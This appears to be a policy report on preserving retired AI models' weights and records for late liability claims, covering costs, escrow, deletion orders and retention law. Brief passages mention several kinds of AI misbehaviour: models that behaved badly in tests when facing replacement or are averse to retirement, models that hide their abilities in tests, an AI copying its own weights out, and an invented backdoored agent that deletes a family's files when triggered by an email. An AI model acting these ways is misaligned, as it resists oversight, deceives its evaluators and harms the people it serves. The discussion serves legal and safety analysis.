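| Restricted running copy | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for a very large model | Highest, because users can reach the system | Best while it lasts, since experts can try new inputs at once | The provider ends access or changes the service around the model |
| Offline storage | Very little for storage, more for staff and security | Lower, but an insider could still copy the files | Good, if somebody can still run the model | The provider loses the keys or the software, closes, or changes its mind |
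| Escrow | Storage plus the holder's fees | A second organisation could leak the weights | Good, and less dependent on the provider | The holder closes, or the conditions leave out injured people |
| Deletion after tests | The cost of the tests | None from the deleted copies | Limited to the questions somebody thought to ask | A later dispute depends on an input nobody tried |

For most models, it would make sense for the provider to keep one copy offline and another in escrow, since the two are unlikely to fail together. A running copy is worth the money mainly when a dispute has already begun.

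### What providers have promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) contains the clearest public promise. Anthropic said it would keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons, none of which was liability: some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers still want to study old ones, and models might have interests that matter morally.

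Model welfare is the most disputed reason to keep the weights. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects to retirement itself and reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to it. *Model weight preservation* doubts that storing one copy would help a model survive in any sense that matters, much as keeping a person's DNA would not keep that person alive. A court does not need to settle this dispute, because any exact copy will do as evidence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison as a critic of the welfare argument, but Willison still wants companies to archive weights.

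The reasons do affect what Anthropic keeps. It promises a report on each retired model, including a staff interview with the model about its development and use. Mowshowitz notes that a model's answers depend heavily on who is asking. An investigator would learn more from a few thousand recorded answers to dosing questions. The promise also doesn't mention the filters and standing instructions around a model, and it might not cover a version that Anthropic fine-tuned for a single customer.

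Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose it on Claude's website and developers can request access. Anthropic picked Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of its character, and it has not promised to do the same for other models. Somebody who suspects that Opus 3 gave harmful advice can therefore test it today, but would probably need a court's help to test Claude 3 Sonnet, which came out on the same day as Opus 3.

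Anthropic's minimum commitment to keep the weights lasts only as long as the company does, and a late claimant is most likely to need a copy from elsewhere once the company is gone. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could also commit to having others take over the weights. The Decoder reports that Anthropic repeats its pledge in Claude's constitution, a document describing how it wants Claude to think and behave. There, Anthropic allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement, and says it will try to preserve the weights even after the company ceases to exist.

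A voluntary promise to keep the weights is least dependable when the model turns out to be faulty. If V1's provider learns in 2035 that V1 recommended excessive doses, the weights become evidence against the provider, and an injured patient has no obvious right to enforce a promise made to users and researchers. The provider may also need the weights for its own defence, but if it does not know what tests on them would show, it may prefer that nobody can run those tests.

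OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparable policy. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether the company stores or deletes the weights of retired models. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in 2025, LatestLY reported that chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. His farewell message concerned only that model and does not help claimants.

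量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article about the campaign by GPT-4o's admirers, reports that in July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by 11 October. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October as the date the original version would be shut down in its API, though later versions remained there. The families suing over GPT-4o have quite different aims from its admirers, but both groups have reason to want the weights preserved.

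Google does not seem to have made a public promise either. In *Proposal*, a developer from the Netherlands asks the company to release Gemini 2.5's weights under a licence for research and preservation.

Meta has less need to promise to keep Llama's weights, because it published them. The same is true of downloadable models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out. But many circulating copies are compressed or altered, so a claimant in 2041 would need to show that a surviving file matches the original. Mistral and Alibaba also sell hosted models whose weights they have not published, and those weights need the same protection as V1's.

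### What it costs to store a large model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Three copies in different places take up 6 terabytes, or 6,000 gigabytes. The table uses Amazon's long-standing US list prices for ordinary cloud storage and for its cheapest archive, where retrieving a file can take 12 hours or more.

| | Ordinary storage | Deep archive |
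|---|---|---|
| Price per gigabyte per month | $0.023 | $0.00099 |
| Three copies for a month | $138 | $5.94 |
| Three copies for a year | $1,656 | $71 |
| Three copies for 25 years | $41,400 | $1,782 |

One archived copy would cost about $24 a year, assuming that prices stay the same and leaving out retrieval charges. That fits the rough estimates in *Model weight preservation*, which reports that three chatbots each put the cost of storing Claude Sonnet 4.5 at under $100 a year.

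If the 25 years start at V1's retirement, they end in July 2053, after the EU directive's last deadlines for slow injuries (1 March 2052 for V1 and 1 June 2053 for V2). A German negligence claim over advice given in 2028 could remain open until 2058, but another five years in the archive would cost $356. Even a provider that retired ten such models a year and kept each for 25 years would eventually pay only about $18,000 a year for all 250.

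A provider therefore can't reasonably say that it deleted V1 to save on storage costs. Anthropic calls preserving weights a "small and low-cost first step".

### Why running and protecting an old model costs more

Running the model costs far more than storing it because the weights have to fit into the memory of expensive chips. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter needs about 16 of them. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, keeping all 16 on for a year costs about $420,000. Five days of testing would cost less than $6,000, so storing V1 and starting it up only when a court needs it is much cheaper than keeping it running.

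Anthropic says the cost and complexity of offering old models rise roughly in proportion to their number. Mowshowitz says engineers have to keep each model compatible with systems that keep changing. The company must also either keep a copy running in case someone wants it or start one on request, which is slow. Mowshowitz supports continued access to major models but admits not knowing the cost to within a factor of ten.

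A model can also become harder to test while it is still online. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so customers using that version cannot set the temperature to zero. Experts in a lawsuit would need more control over the model than ordinary customers get.

By 2041, the main difficulty may be finding anything that can run V1. In 2025, Nvidia released a new version of its main programming tools that no longer supports chips it launched in 2017. Storage goes out of date too. Data tape can last for about 30 years, but the newest common type of tape drive, LTO-10, cannot read tapes made for the previous type. Somebody has to copy the files to new media from time to time and check that nothing has changed.

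The provider should therefore store V1's software and settings with the weights, along with a set of inputs and the answers V1 gave. If engineers later have to rewrite the software for newer chips, they can use these answers to check that the new system behaves like V1. They should also run this check every few years, while people who remember the system still work there. A week or two of work by a couple of engineers would cost more than keeping V1 in the archive for 25 years.

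Security is another continuing expense. Two terabytes fit on a drive small enough for an employee to carry out in a pocket. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described 38 ways of stealing model weights. Offline storage makes most remote attacks much harder, but it does not stop a dishonest employee or someone who bribes one. When Meta gave the first Llama weights to approved researchers in 2023, somebody leaked them publicly within about a week.

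### Putting a copy in escrow

Software buyers already use escrow. A supplier deposits its source code with a specialist firm, which gives the code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI provider could deposit its weights the same way, and the copy could survive the provider's insolvency if somebody had paid the fees in advance. If the holder charged $3,000 a year, 25 years would cost $75,000, more than storage alone but still little for a company that can train such a model.

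The usual conditions for releasing the weights would not help the patient in Claim A, who has no contract with either company. The agreement for V1 should let the holder release the weights to an independent expert whenever a court orders it, even if the provider no longer exists. It should also forbid the provider from withdrawing the deposit before the last deadline for claims.

Every extra holder of the weights is another possible source of a leak. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Encryption reduces this risk, especially if the provider splits the key into three parts. Any two parts can open the file, but one alone reveals nothing. The provider, the escrow firm and a public body could hold one part each. The file could then still be opened if the provider closed, but losing two parts would have the same effect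 as deleting the file.

An escrow firm may also spend 25 years storing files that do not work. It should load V1 at the start, run it on the recorded inputs and compare the answers before the provider switches off the service.

### Deleting a model after a final set of tests

A provider that wants to delete V1 can first test it on many hypothetical patients and store the answers. Deleting V1 then removes the risk that someone steals the provider's own copies, and some of the stored answers might settle a dispute. In Claim A, if V1 gave excessive doses to most hypothetical patients with weak kidneys, the patient would have good initial evidence for the claim.

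No set of tests can cover everything, though. Ten ages, ten weights, ten levels of kidney function and 200 drugs already make 200,000 combinations, and a doctor can phrase each of them in many ways. The tests would probably miss rare errors, and they would almost certainly miss the backdoor in Claim C.

The provider also has an interest in choosing questions that V1 answers well. An independent tester should therefore choose at least some of them, starting with complaints from hospitals and patients. Even then, deletion is clearly the worst option for claimants, and the provider would need a reason other than the small saving on storage to justify it.

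### Models that may be too dangerous to keep

Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models' weights. A capable model may hide its abilities in tests before release, and people kept discovering abilities in GPT-4 for months after it came out. If Anthropic learned that a model already in use could help build biological weapons or improve itself, it would have to shut the model down quickly. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Häggström thinks this situation is plausible enough to rule out an unconditional promise.

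*Model weight preservation* finds the argument fairly compelling and favours a promise with exceptions for safety. It adds that an absolute promise would not be credible anyway, since few people would expect a company to keep a model it considered catastrophic. The exception for extreme cases in Claude's constitution might already cover such a model.

One of Häggström's readers suggests, as a compromise, that researchers keep the dangerous model in an isolated facility for a limited time and then delete it. This suits late claims fairly well. If free models can do the same things ten years later, a stolen copy of V1 adds little danger, while an injured patient may need V1 more than ever. The provider could review the risk every few years and delete the weights only if it remained severe.

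If a theft could kill large numbers of people, though, the provider should delete the model at once. A patient who loses evidence can still receive money from an insurer or a compensation fund, but nobody can recall stolen weights. After such a deletion, it would be fair for the law to presume a defect if the claimant can show that a defect is plausible, because the provider chose to release the model and the patient had no part in the decision to destroy it. Deletion also does little good if others keep their copies. In the invented case, the provider would have to persuade V2's maker to delete V1 too, and possibly V2.

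### Orders to destroy a model

A provider that used data unlawfully to develop a model may also have to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos. The FTC had accused Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

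An order to delete a model can destroy evidence that injured people need. The FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters. Staff followed or searched some of them, or called the police. Under a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. A customer who later wanted to show that the system was biased might have needed those models.

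The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that those regulators could order a company to erase an AI model developed with unlawfully processed personal data. They must first consider whether this is proportionate and whether erasing part of the data would be enough. An individual's request for erasure is less likely to lead to the model being erased, because companies can often remove the person's records or filter the model's answers instead. Whether the weights themselves contain personal data depends partly on how easily somebody can extract it.

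Copyright owners can also ask a court to order models destroyed. The New York Times, in its original complaint, requested the destruction of GPT models that incorporated its articles. If it won such an order, people with unrelated claims about the same models could lose their best evidence. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors over pirated books, by contrast, required it to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but did not require it to destroy its models.

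### Reconciling a deletion order with later claims

A deletion order is meant to stop a company from benefiting from data it had no right to use. Keeping a sealed copy that the company cannot open achieves nearly the same result. Suppose a regulator finds in 2030 that V1's provider trained it on stolen medical records. It could order the provider to stop using V1 at once, give one encrypted copy to an independent custodian and destroy all the others. An independent expert could run the copy only if a court ordered it for a particular claim. The custodian would delete it once the last deadline had passed and any remaining lawsuits had ended.

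Existing law offers some ways to preserve material that might otherwise be destroyed. In 2019, the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete Facebook users' data and the algorithms derived from it, except for material that a court order or other legal obligation required the company to keep. US copyright law lets a court impound infringing copies during a case and, at the end, order a "reasonable disposition" other than destruction. EU privacy law lets regulators restrict the use of personal data instead of ordering its erasure, and restricted data may still serve as evidence in legal claims.

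These rules work best for claims that somebody has already made. In 2030 the patient in Claim A has no symptoms, so no court has ordered anybody to keep V1 for that claim. Under EU privacy law, a provider would find it hard to justify keeping personal data merely because an unknown person might sue one day. The regulator should therefore provide for future claims in the order itself. Before deciding, it should ask what people used the model for, whether anyone has complained, and how long injuries from those uses take to appear. A court could appoint somebody to speak for future claimants, as US courts do in asbestos bankruptcies.

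People whose data went into the model may reasonably object to a sealed copy, because it can still contain what the model memorised about them. Their objection should prevail if the model is unlikely to have hurt anyone. Hardly anybody trying to prove an injury 20 years later will need a model that sorted holiday photos, so a regulator can have it destroyed. The case for keeping a sealed copy of V1 is much stronger, because V1 advised doctors on drug doses. If the regulator still decides on deletion, it should first have an independent expert run the final tests and keep the answers, with the personal data removed.

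## Choosing which records to keep, and for how long

Stored weights let an expert ask V1 new questions in 2041, but they do not contain the hospital's instructions, the provider's filters or users' conversations. Companies keep those records separately and can routinely delete them years before anyone needs them.

### What has to survive besides the weights

| Record | Claims most at risk without it | Reason |
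|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | A | The provider can blame the hospital's instructions for the dose |
| Filters | A | Nobody can tell whether a check on doses existed or worked |
| Tools and retrieved documents | C, sometimes A and D | The trigger or the wrong information may have come from a document the model read |
| Settings, such as temperature | None by itself | An expert can test several settings, with less certain results |
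| Evaluation results | B | They show what the provider knew before release |
| Incident reports | B | They show when the provider first heard of the problem |
| Release decisions | B | They show whether a manager accepted a known risk |
| Logs | A, C and D | They connect the loss with a particular model |

Claim B depends most on the provider's records, because the patient probably has to prove negligence. If testers saw excessive doses in January 2027 and a manager approved the release anyway, records of the test results and the approval could win the case for the patient. Without those records, the patient might prove that V1 was wrong but struggle to prove that anyone was careless.

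In Claim C, V2 might have opened an email containing the trigger and then used a file-management tool to delete the family's documents. A log of what the family typed would contain only a harmless request before the loss. The deployer therefore has to save what V2 read and which tools it used.

The company in Claim D needs the original conversation, because its handbook does not mention V1. It also needs its 2028 contract, which may limit what the provider owes.

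Such records are easy to lose even when the harm appears quickly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants providers to keep records continuously because early signs of an incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of the incident.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets very different retention periods for the technical documentation and logs of high-risk systems, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years, and a non-EU provider's authorised representative must keep a copy for the same time. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets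 a similar minimum for deployers.

The ten years do not cover logs. Ku and Siddiqui assumed otherwise in an early draft of their paper, then corrected the mistake. A patient could argue that six months is never a suitable period for keeping logs from software that recommends drug doses, since the injuries can take years to appear, but Article 19 does not specify a longer period.

Even a log that survives may not show how much a person was exposed to the system. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

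#### Why these rules may miss Claim A

The log rule would probably not cover the patient in Claim A, because the EU has postponed it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which National Law Review says include those used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

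Software that recommends drug doses usually counts as a medical device. The patient followed V1's advice before the provider retired V1 on 15 July 2028, so the log rule did not yet apply to the hospital's software.

The software could stay exempt after August 2028. Under the amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, a type of system already on the market can remain on sale without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. If the hospital's supplier replaced V1 in July 2028, that change would come too early to end the exemption. The next replacement, perhaps in late 2029, might end it, but by then the hospital could have deleted the patient's log.

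#### The EU code for general-purpose models

V1 is a general-purpose model, so its provider would look to the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models. Under its transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories must keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model reached the market and protect the documents from accidental changes.

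The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) adds two retention periods for models that pose a systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. Signatories keep descriptions of the model's design, tests and safeguards for ten years after release. They keep incident records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later.

The ten years originally ran from the model's withdrawal from the market, under the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That rule would have protected V1's documentation until 15 July 2038 instead of 1 March 2037, but protection would still have ended too early for Claim A. The change matters more for a model that stays on sale for many years.

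A provider might also shorten the retention period by treating several versions as one model. Under the code, the period starts on the day "the model" reached the market, even for documents about updated versions. If a company launched a model in 2027 and updated it in 2030, it could argue that it may discard the update's documents in 2037. But people could still sue over the update until 2040 if a court treated it as a separate product.

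The incident rule could fail the patient in Claim B. If another hospital reports a similar illness in 2031 and the provider investigates, the resulting file should describe the chain of events, the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. The patient needs this information, but the provider could discard the file in 2036, two years before the defect in V1 comes to light. The code also defines monitoring after release as ending at retirement, so it lets the provider stop looking for V1's victims in July 2028.

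#### California, New York and the model bill

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most powerful AI models. The amended New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Both laws let developers remove sensitive details from the safety documents they publish, provided they keep the unredacted information for five years (PolicyRisk, on California; Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, on New York). This rule does not cover users' conversations.

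The New York State Senate's original bill would have preserved more by requiring large developers to keep their test results, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, for as long as they deployed a model and five years afterwards. An expert with the stored weights could have used those details to check the provider's results. The Senate's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that version. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a similar period for safety protocols.

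The Future of Life Institute's model bill covers a wider range of records, including logs of the model's behaviour, test results and incident reports. Developers would have to keep them for at least six years after deploying or releasing the model. If a developer can't produce the records for the period relevant to the harm, the court may draw an *adverse inference*, assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

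Because the six years start at release, a log from the model's fifth year must be kept for only one more year. It is also unclear whether a court could draw the inference in 2041, when V1's provider would have been free to delete its records since 2033. The patient could argue that, under the bill, a failure to produce the records is enough for the inference. The provider would reply that it cannot have failed to produce something the bill allowed it to destroy. The provider's reading seems fairer, but it makes the inference useless for most late claims. A legislature could avoid the problem by matching the record-keeping period to the deadline for suing.

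#### How the periods compare with the deadlines for suing

The table shows when each period would end if the rule covered V1. The last two columns show the time from when a company could discard the records to the EU directive's ordinary and extended cut-offs.

| Rule | Records | Period and start | End for V1 | Before 1 March 2037 | Before 1 March 2052 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation | 10 years from release or first use | 1 March 2037 | No gap | 15 years |
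| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs | At least 6 months, presumably from each entry | 1 December 2028, for advice given on 1 June 2028 | Over 8 years | Over 23 years |
| EU code | Model documentation | 10 years from release | 1 March 2037 | No gap | 15 years |
| EU code | Incident records | At least 5 years from the incident or document | 2036, for a 2031 incident | About 1 year | About 16 years |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Unredacted safety information | 5 years, presumably from publication | 1 March 2032 | 5 years | 20 years |
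| Model bill | Logs, tests and incident reports | At least 6 years from deployment or release | 1 March 2033 | 4 years | 19 years |

All of these periods are much shorter than the 25-year limit for injuries that are slow to appear. The ten-year periods end on the same day as the ordinary cut-off, so somebody who sues in the final week should ask for the documents immediately.

Providers can keep most of these documents longer than the law requires. Standing instructions, filter settings, test results and release decisions usually contain little personal data and take up little storage space. V1's provider should store them with the weights until July 2053, and longer if a lawsuit is still under way then.

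### Frimpong's decommissioning checklist

Frimpong's checklist is for the organisation that used an AI system, such as the hospital or the company in Claim D. It has thirteen steps, numbered from 0.

The organisation first records why it is withdrawing the system and who authorised the withdrawal (step 0). It archives the system's outputs and logs, with a timeline of the actions that followed each decision (step 1), and describes what the system was for and how people actually used it (step 2). It then reviews failures and near misses (step 3) and looks for the system's outputs in its own data (step 4). It compares its working procedures from before and after the system (step 5), checks whether staff can still do the work without it (step 6), and collects complaints and evidence of lost trust or unfair exclusion (step 7).

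The remaining steps deal with repair. The organisation gives people a way to challenge old decisions (step 8) and names an officer responsible for the remaining risks (step 9). It corrects what it can (step 10), tells the public what has changed (step 11), and applies the lessons to its purchasing and audits (step 12).

Steps 4 and 5 could prevent some late harm. In 2028, the hospital could find every patient whose file contains a dose from V1 and have a pharmacist check the riskiest cases. The company in Claim D could notice that V1 had rewritten its recovery procedure and test the procedure before an emergency.

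The checklist is less useful for proving a claim in 2041. It requires a data retention plan but sets no retention period, and it has no step for preserving or testing the model. It is also a lot of work for a hospital that changes its model every sixteen months, and many hospitals would treat the change as an ordinary software update. Steps 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9 would probably be enough for a routine replacement. The full checklist makes more sense when an organisation withdraws a system because it failed.

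Frimpong also wants legal protection for organisations that honestly complete steps 1, 3 and 9, similar to the protection for people who report aviation incidents. Frimpong expects that without it, only organisations with little to hide will use the checklist. Protection from fines seems reasonable. But if the protection also kept organisations' reports out of civil cases, it would hide the evidence that a patient needs to prove negligence.

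### Ku and Siddiqui's preservation package

Ku and Siddiqui's procedure begins when somebody relies on the model, years before any dispute. Applied to the hospital, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before a prescription becomes final, the software records the model version, the service running it, the input, the instructions, the documents consulted, the tool permissions, the time and the result.
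2. A separate organisation verifies the record and signs it. If the hospital controls the verifier, nobody may describe the check as independent.
3. The hospital notes whether V1 is available, in escrow, due for retirement or gone.
4. While V1 is still running, a tester repeats the same input to see how often the answer changes by chance.
5. The tester then changes one detail, such as a kidney test result, using rules fixed in advance, and keeps every answer.
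6. The hospital lists the questions it did not test.

The number of repetitions in step 4 depends on how certain the hospital needs to be. Suppose V1 gives the same answer *n* times in a row. The true rate of random changes could still be above zero, and a standard formula, the 95% Wilson interval, puts its upper limit at:

3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

If a model gives the same answer 30 times, the upper limit on the rate of different answers is about 11.4%. Bringing that limit below 2.4% takes 157 identical answers. Both figures assume that the repetitions are independent, which Ku and Siddiqui warn may not be true of a hosted model.

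In step 5, a difference counts only if chance is an unlikely explanation and even the low end of the estimate is large enough to matter in practice. The hospital has to decide beforehand how large is large enough. If the result doesn't meet this standard, it is inconclusive, and the detail may still have made a difference.

Fixing the rules in advance is the best part of the procedure, because it prevents either side from choosing the test that suits it once a lawsuit has begun. But running every step for every decision would be impractical. A hospital that makes 10,000 decisions a day would need 1.57 million extra requests a day to repeat each one 157 times. It could record every decision but repeat only a few hundred typical cases for each model version.

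The package works best when people can predict the question, as an employer can with discrimination claims. In Claim A, the package would help if the tester had varied the patient's kidney function. It would almost certainly miss the backdoor in Claim C, as would a final set of tests before deletion.

Both procedures date from 2026, and nobody appears to have tested either in a real claim. Ku and Siddiqui stress that theirs does not determine what a court must accept. A judge might rely on an ordinary, unsigned hospital log, or find a complete package unhelpful.

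### How much storage a deployer needs

Suppose the prescribing software makes 10,000 decisions a day and each record takes up 5 kilobytes, or about two pages of plain text:

10,000 × 5 kilobytes = 50 megabytes a day

50 megabytes × 365 days × 10 years ≈ 180 gigabytes

At the ordinary storage price used earlier for the weights, 180 gigabytes costs about $4 a month. Twenty-five years of records would take up about 460 gigabytes and cost less than $11 a month. The records from V1's 502 days on the market would take up 25 gigabytes.

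Retrieved documents can make the archive much larger. If the software looked up 200 kilobytes of drug guidance for each decision and saved a copy each time, the total would exceed 7 terabytes in ten years. But the software would use the same guidance repeatedly, so the hospital could save each document once and note in each decision's record which one the software used.

Storage costs are therefore a poor reason to delete logs after six months. Privacy is a much better reason, because after ten years the hospital would hold 36.5 million records of prescriptions, diagnoses and test results, and one theft could expose all of them.

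### The conflict with privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets organisations keep personally identifying data only for as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and gives health data extra protection. People can often have their data erased, but an organisation can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim. As with the weights, that exception is much weaker before anyone has complained.

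The AI Act does not resolve the conflict between keeping records and deleting personal data, because Article 19 allows data protection law to override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Under the Act, providers that use sensitive data to detect bias must also delete that data when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. An applicant who later sues for discrimination may be able to see the test results but not the data behind them. A voluntary British code, summarised in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), recommends disposing of data securely at the end of a system's life.

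A law that sets a retention period for particular records would solve much of the problem, because an organisation can keep personal data when the law requires it. German doctors, for instance, generally have to keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends, but must keep records of radiation treatment for thirty. If the hospital put V1's recommendation in the patient's file, the ten-year rule would protect it until at least 2038, and longer if treatment continued. A thirty-year rule for AI-recommended doses of drugs that can cause slow damage would protect it well past 2041.

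Such a rule should cover only uses that can cause slow or hidden injuries. There is no similar reason to keep every chatbot conversation about recipes.

Confidentiality can also limit which records a provider keeps. The company in Claim D may not want the provider to keep conversations about its accounts and security, and some providers let business customers opt out of storage. If the company opts out, its own copy may be the only one.

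### How to keep less personal data

The hospital can make long storage safer by encrypting each patient's records with a separate key. An independent custodian would hold the keys and release one only to the patient or on a court's order. A thief who copied the archive could not read it, and the hospital could not use old records for another purpose. If a patient had a right to erasure, the custodian could destroy that patient's key and leave other patients' records intact. Encrypted records are still personal data, so the hospital would need a legal basis for keeping them.

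Another method is to keep a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code. Ku and Siddiqui's package can contain a hash of the input instead of the input. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of ten years of decisions would take about 1.2 gigabytes. If the patient produced the 2028 record in 2041, a matching hash would show that nobody had changed it.

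A hash is useless if everyone has lost the record, because nobody can work out the dose from the hash alone. The exception is a very short record, which somebody could guess by trying every likely combination of drug, dose and birth date. To prevent this, the software should add a long random number to each record before computing the hash.

The hospital could also keep a random sample of decisions, which can reveal patterns, as in the dispute over ChatGPT's logs. If the hospital used V1 throughout its 502 days on the market and kept a random 1% of decisions, it would have about 50,000 records. If V1 gave an excessive dose once in every 1,000 decisions, about 50 of those records would show the error. But if a patient received a single recommendation, there would be a 1% chance that the sample included it. The hospital should also keep every decision about patients at particular risk, such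 as those with weak kidneys, and every case in which a doctor overruled V1.

Patients can keep their own records without creating this conflict, because the GDPR does not restrict what people privately keep about themselves. The hospital could give each patient a file showing the dose, the facts V1 used, the model version, the service and the date, and leave a hash of the file with an independent body. The patient could then prove in 2041 that the file was genuine, even if the hospital had closed.

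Many people would lose such a file within thirteen years, so storing it in a national electronic health record would be safer than keeping it on a phone. The family in Claim C has a stronger reason to keep a copy elsewhere, because V2 could destroy its own log along with the family's other files.

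## Tracing versions and the models derived from them

A record that names V1 helps the patient in Claim A only if the name still identifies one particular set of weights. If the provider learns that V1 is defective, it has to find V2 and every other model built from V1, most of which may not have V1 in their names.

### Finding the version behind an old answer

An *alias* is a name that the provider moves to newer weights from time to time, as DeepSeek did with "deepseek-chat". Facchini read the documentation of five providers and one hosting company and found that four of the six use aliases. Mistral warns that alias users may see changes without notice. Four also offer *pinned* names, which should stay fixed. Anthropic's promise about pinned names is the firmest, but it doesn't cover the infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. None of the contracts guarantees a stable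 model.

A hospital should therefore request a pinned version and record the model name the service returns and the settings for each decision. Facchini had no returned names for 2025 and later had to identify the models from billing records. The amounts of text billed matched for three of the four models. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back a year, so identifying the fourth depended on the program Facchini had used. Old invoices could help the patient in the same way if the hospital downloads them in time.

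Wolfrath and colleagues want medical journals to require exact version names, just as clinical studies must report drug lot numbers. This won't work for products such as Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence, which have no release or retirement dates for individual versions and made up about 10% of the model mentions they counted. A doctor who uses one of these products can record only its name and the date. To identify the model later, the supplier would have to keep a dated list of the models inside the product.

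Anyone who holds the weights can identify them more reliably with a hash. If V1's provider publishes the hash at release, an expert who finds a file in 2041 can check whether it is V1. A digital signature also shows who published the file. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models. But a compressed copy of V1 has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. Neither a hash nor a signature proves which weights a hosted service was running.

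### Undisclosed changes in hosted models

Hosted services sometimes run something other than the model they advertise. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published, and found detectable differences in 11. A company may use different settings or compress a model to save money, so these differences do not prove dishonesty.

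Facchini also found a change in another pinned model, Claude Fable 5.1, whose preference for founders from elite universities grew by about a quarter between two tests run five weeks apart in autumn 2026. Unlike the individual changes in GPT-4.1, this one passed the strictest statistical test. The first fifth of the second run took 48 minutes and the rest took only 18, so something about the service may have varied, but Facchini could not tell what.

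Resellers can profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) describes a test for this that compares the reseller's and the official service's answers to questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 services and raised no false alarms when it compared each service with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%.

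*AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools models choose in predetermined situations, because small changes to the instructions rarely alter those choices. This method distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs tested.

A reseller that switches models for only some requests is harder to catch. Honest services also change settings without documenting them, so *API-TAIL* (2026) first corrects for shifts that affect all the answers and then counts the answers that still look unusual. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to identify the substitute model and estimate how often the reseller uses it.

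These tests need a trusted sample of the real model's behaviour, which is hard to get once the model is retired. A hospital could run a test every month while V1 is online and keep the results. The provider could include the same questions among the inputs and answers it stores with V1's weights.

In Claim D, only a document survives. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to link text to a model. Models retain data from late in training slightly better than data from early in training, and developers usually shuffle the data at random. The researchers compared copies of a model that had been trained on the last part of its data in different orders, and checked which copy made the text most likely. With 640 tokens from a model with 7 billion parameters, the typical result would arise by chance about once in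 700 times, although results varied widely.

To use this method, the company in Claim D would need the provider's training data and an unfinished copy of V1 to retrain. Staff may also have rewritten the document since 2028. The test is more useful to a provider investigating its own model than to a customer acting alone.

### What lineage records contain

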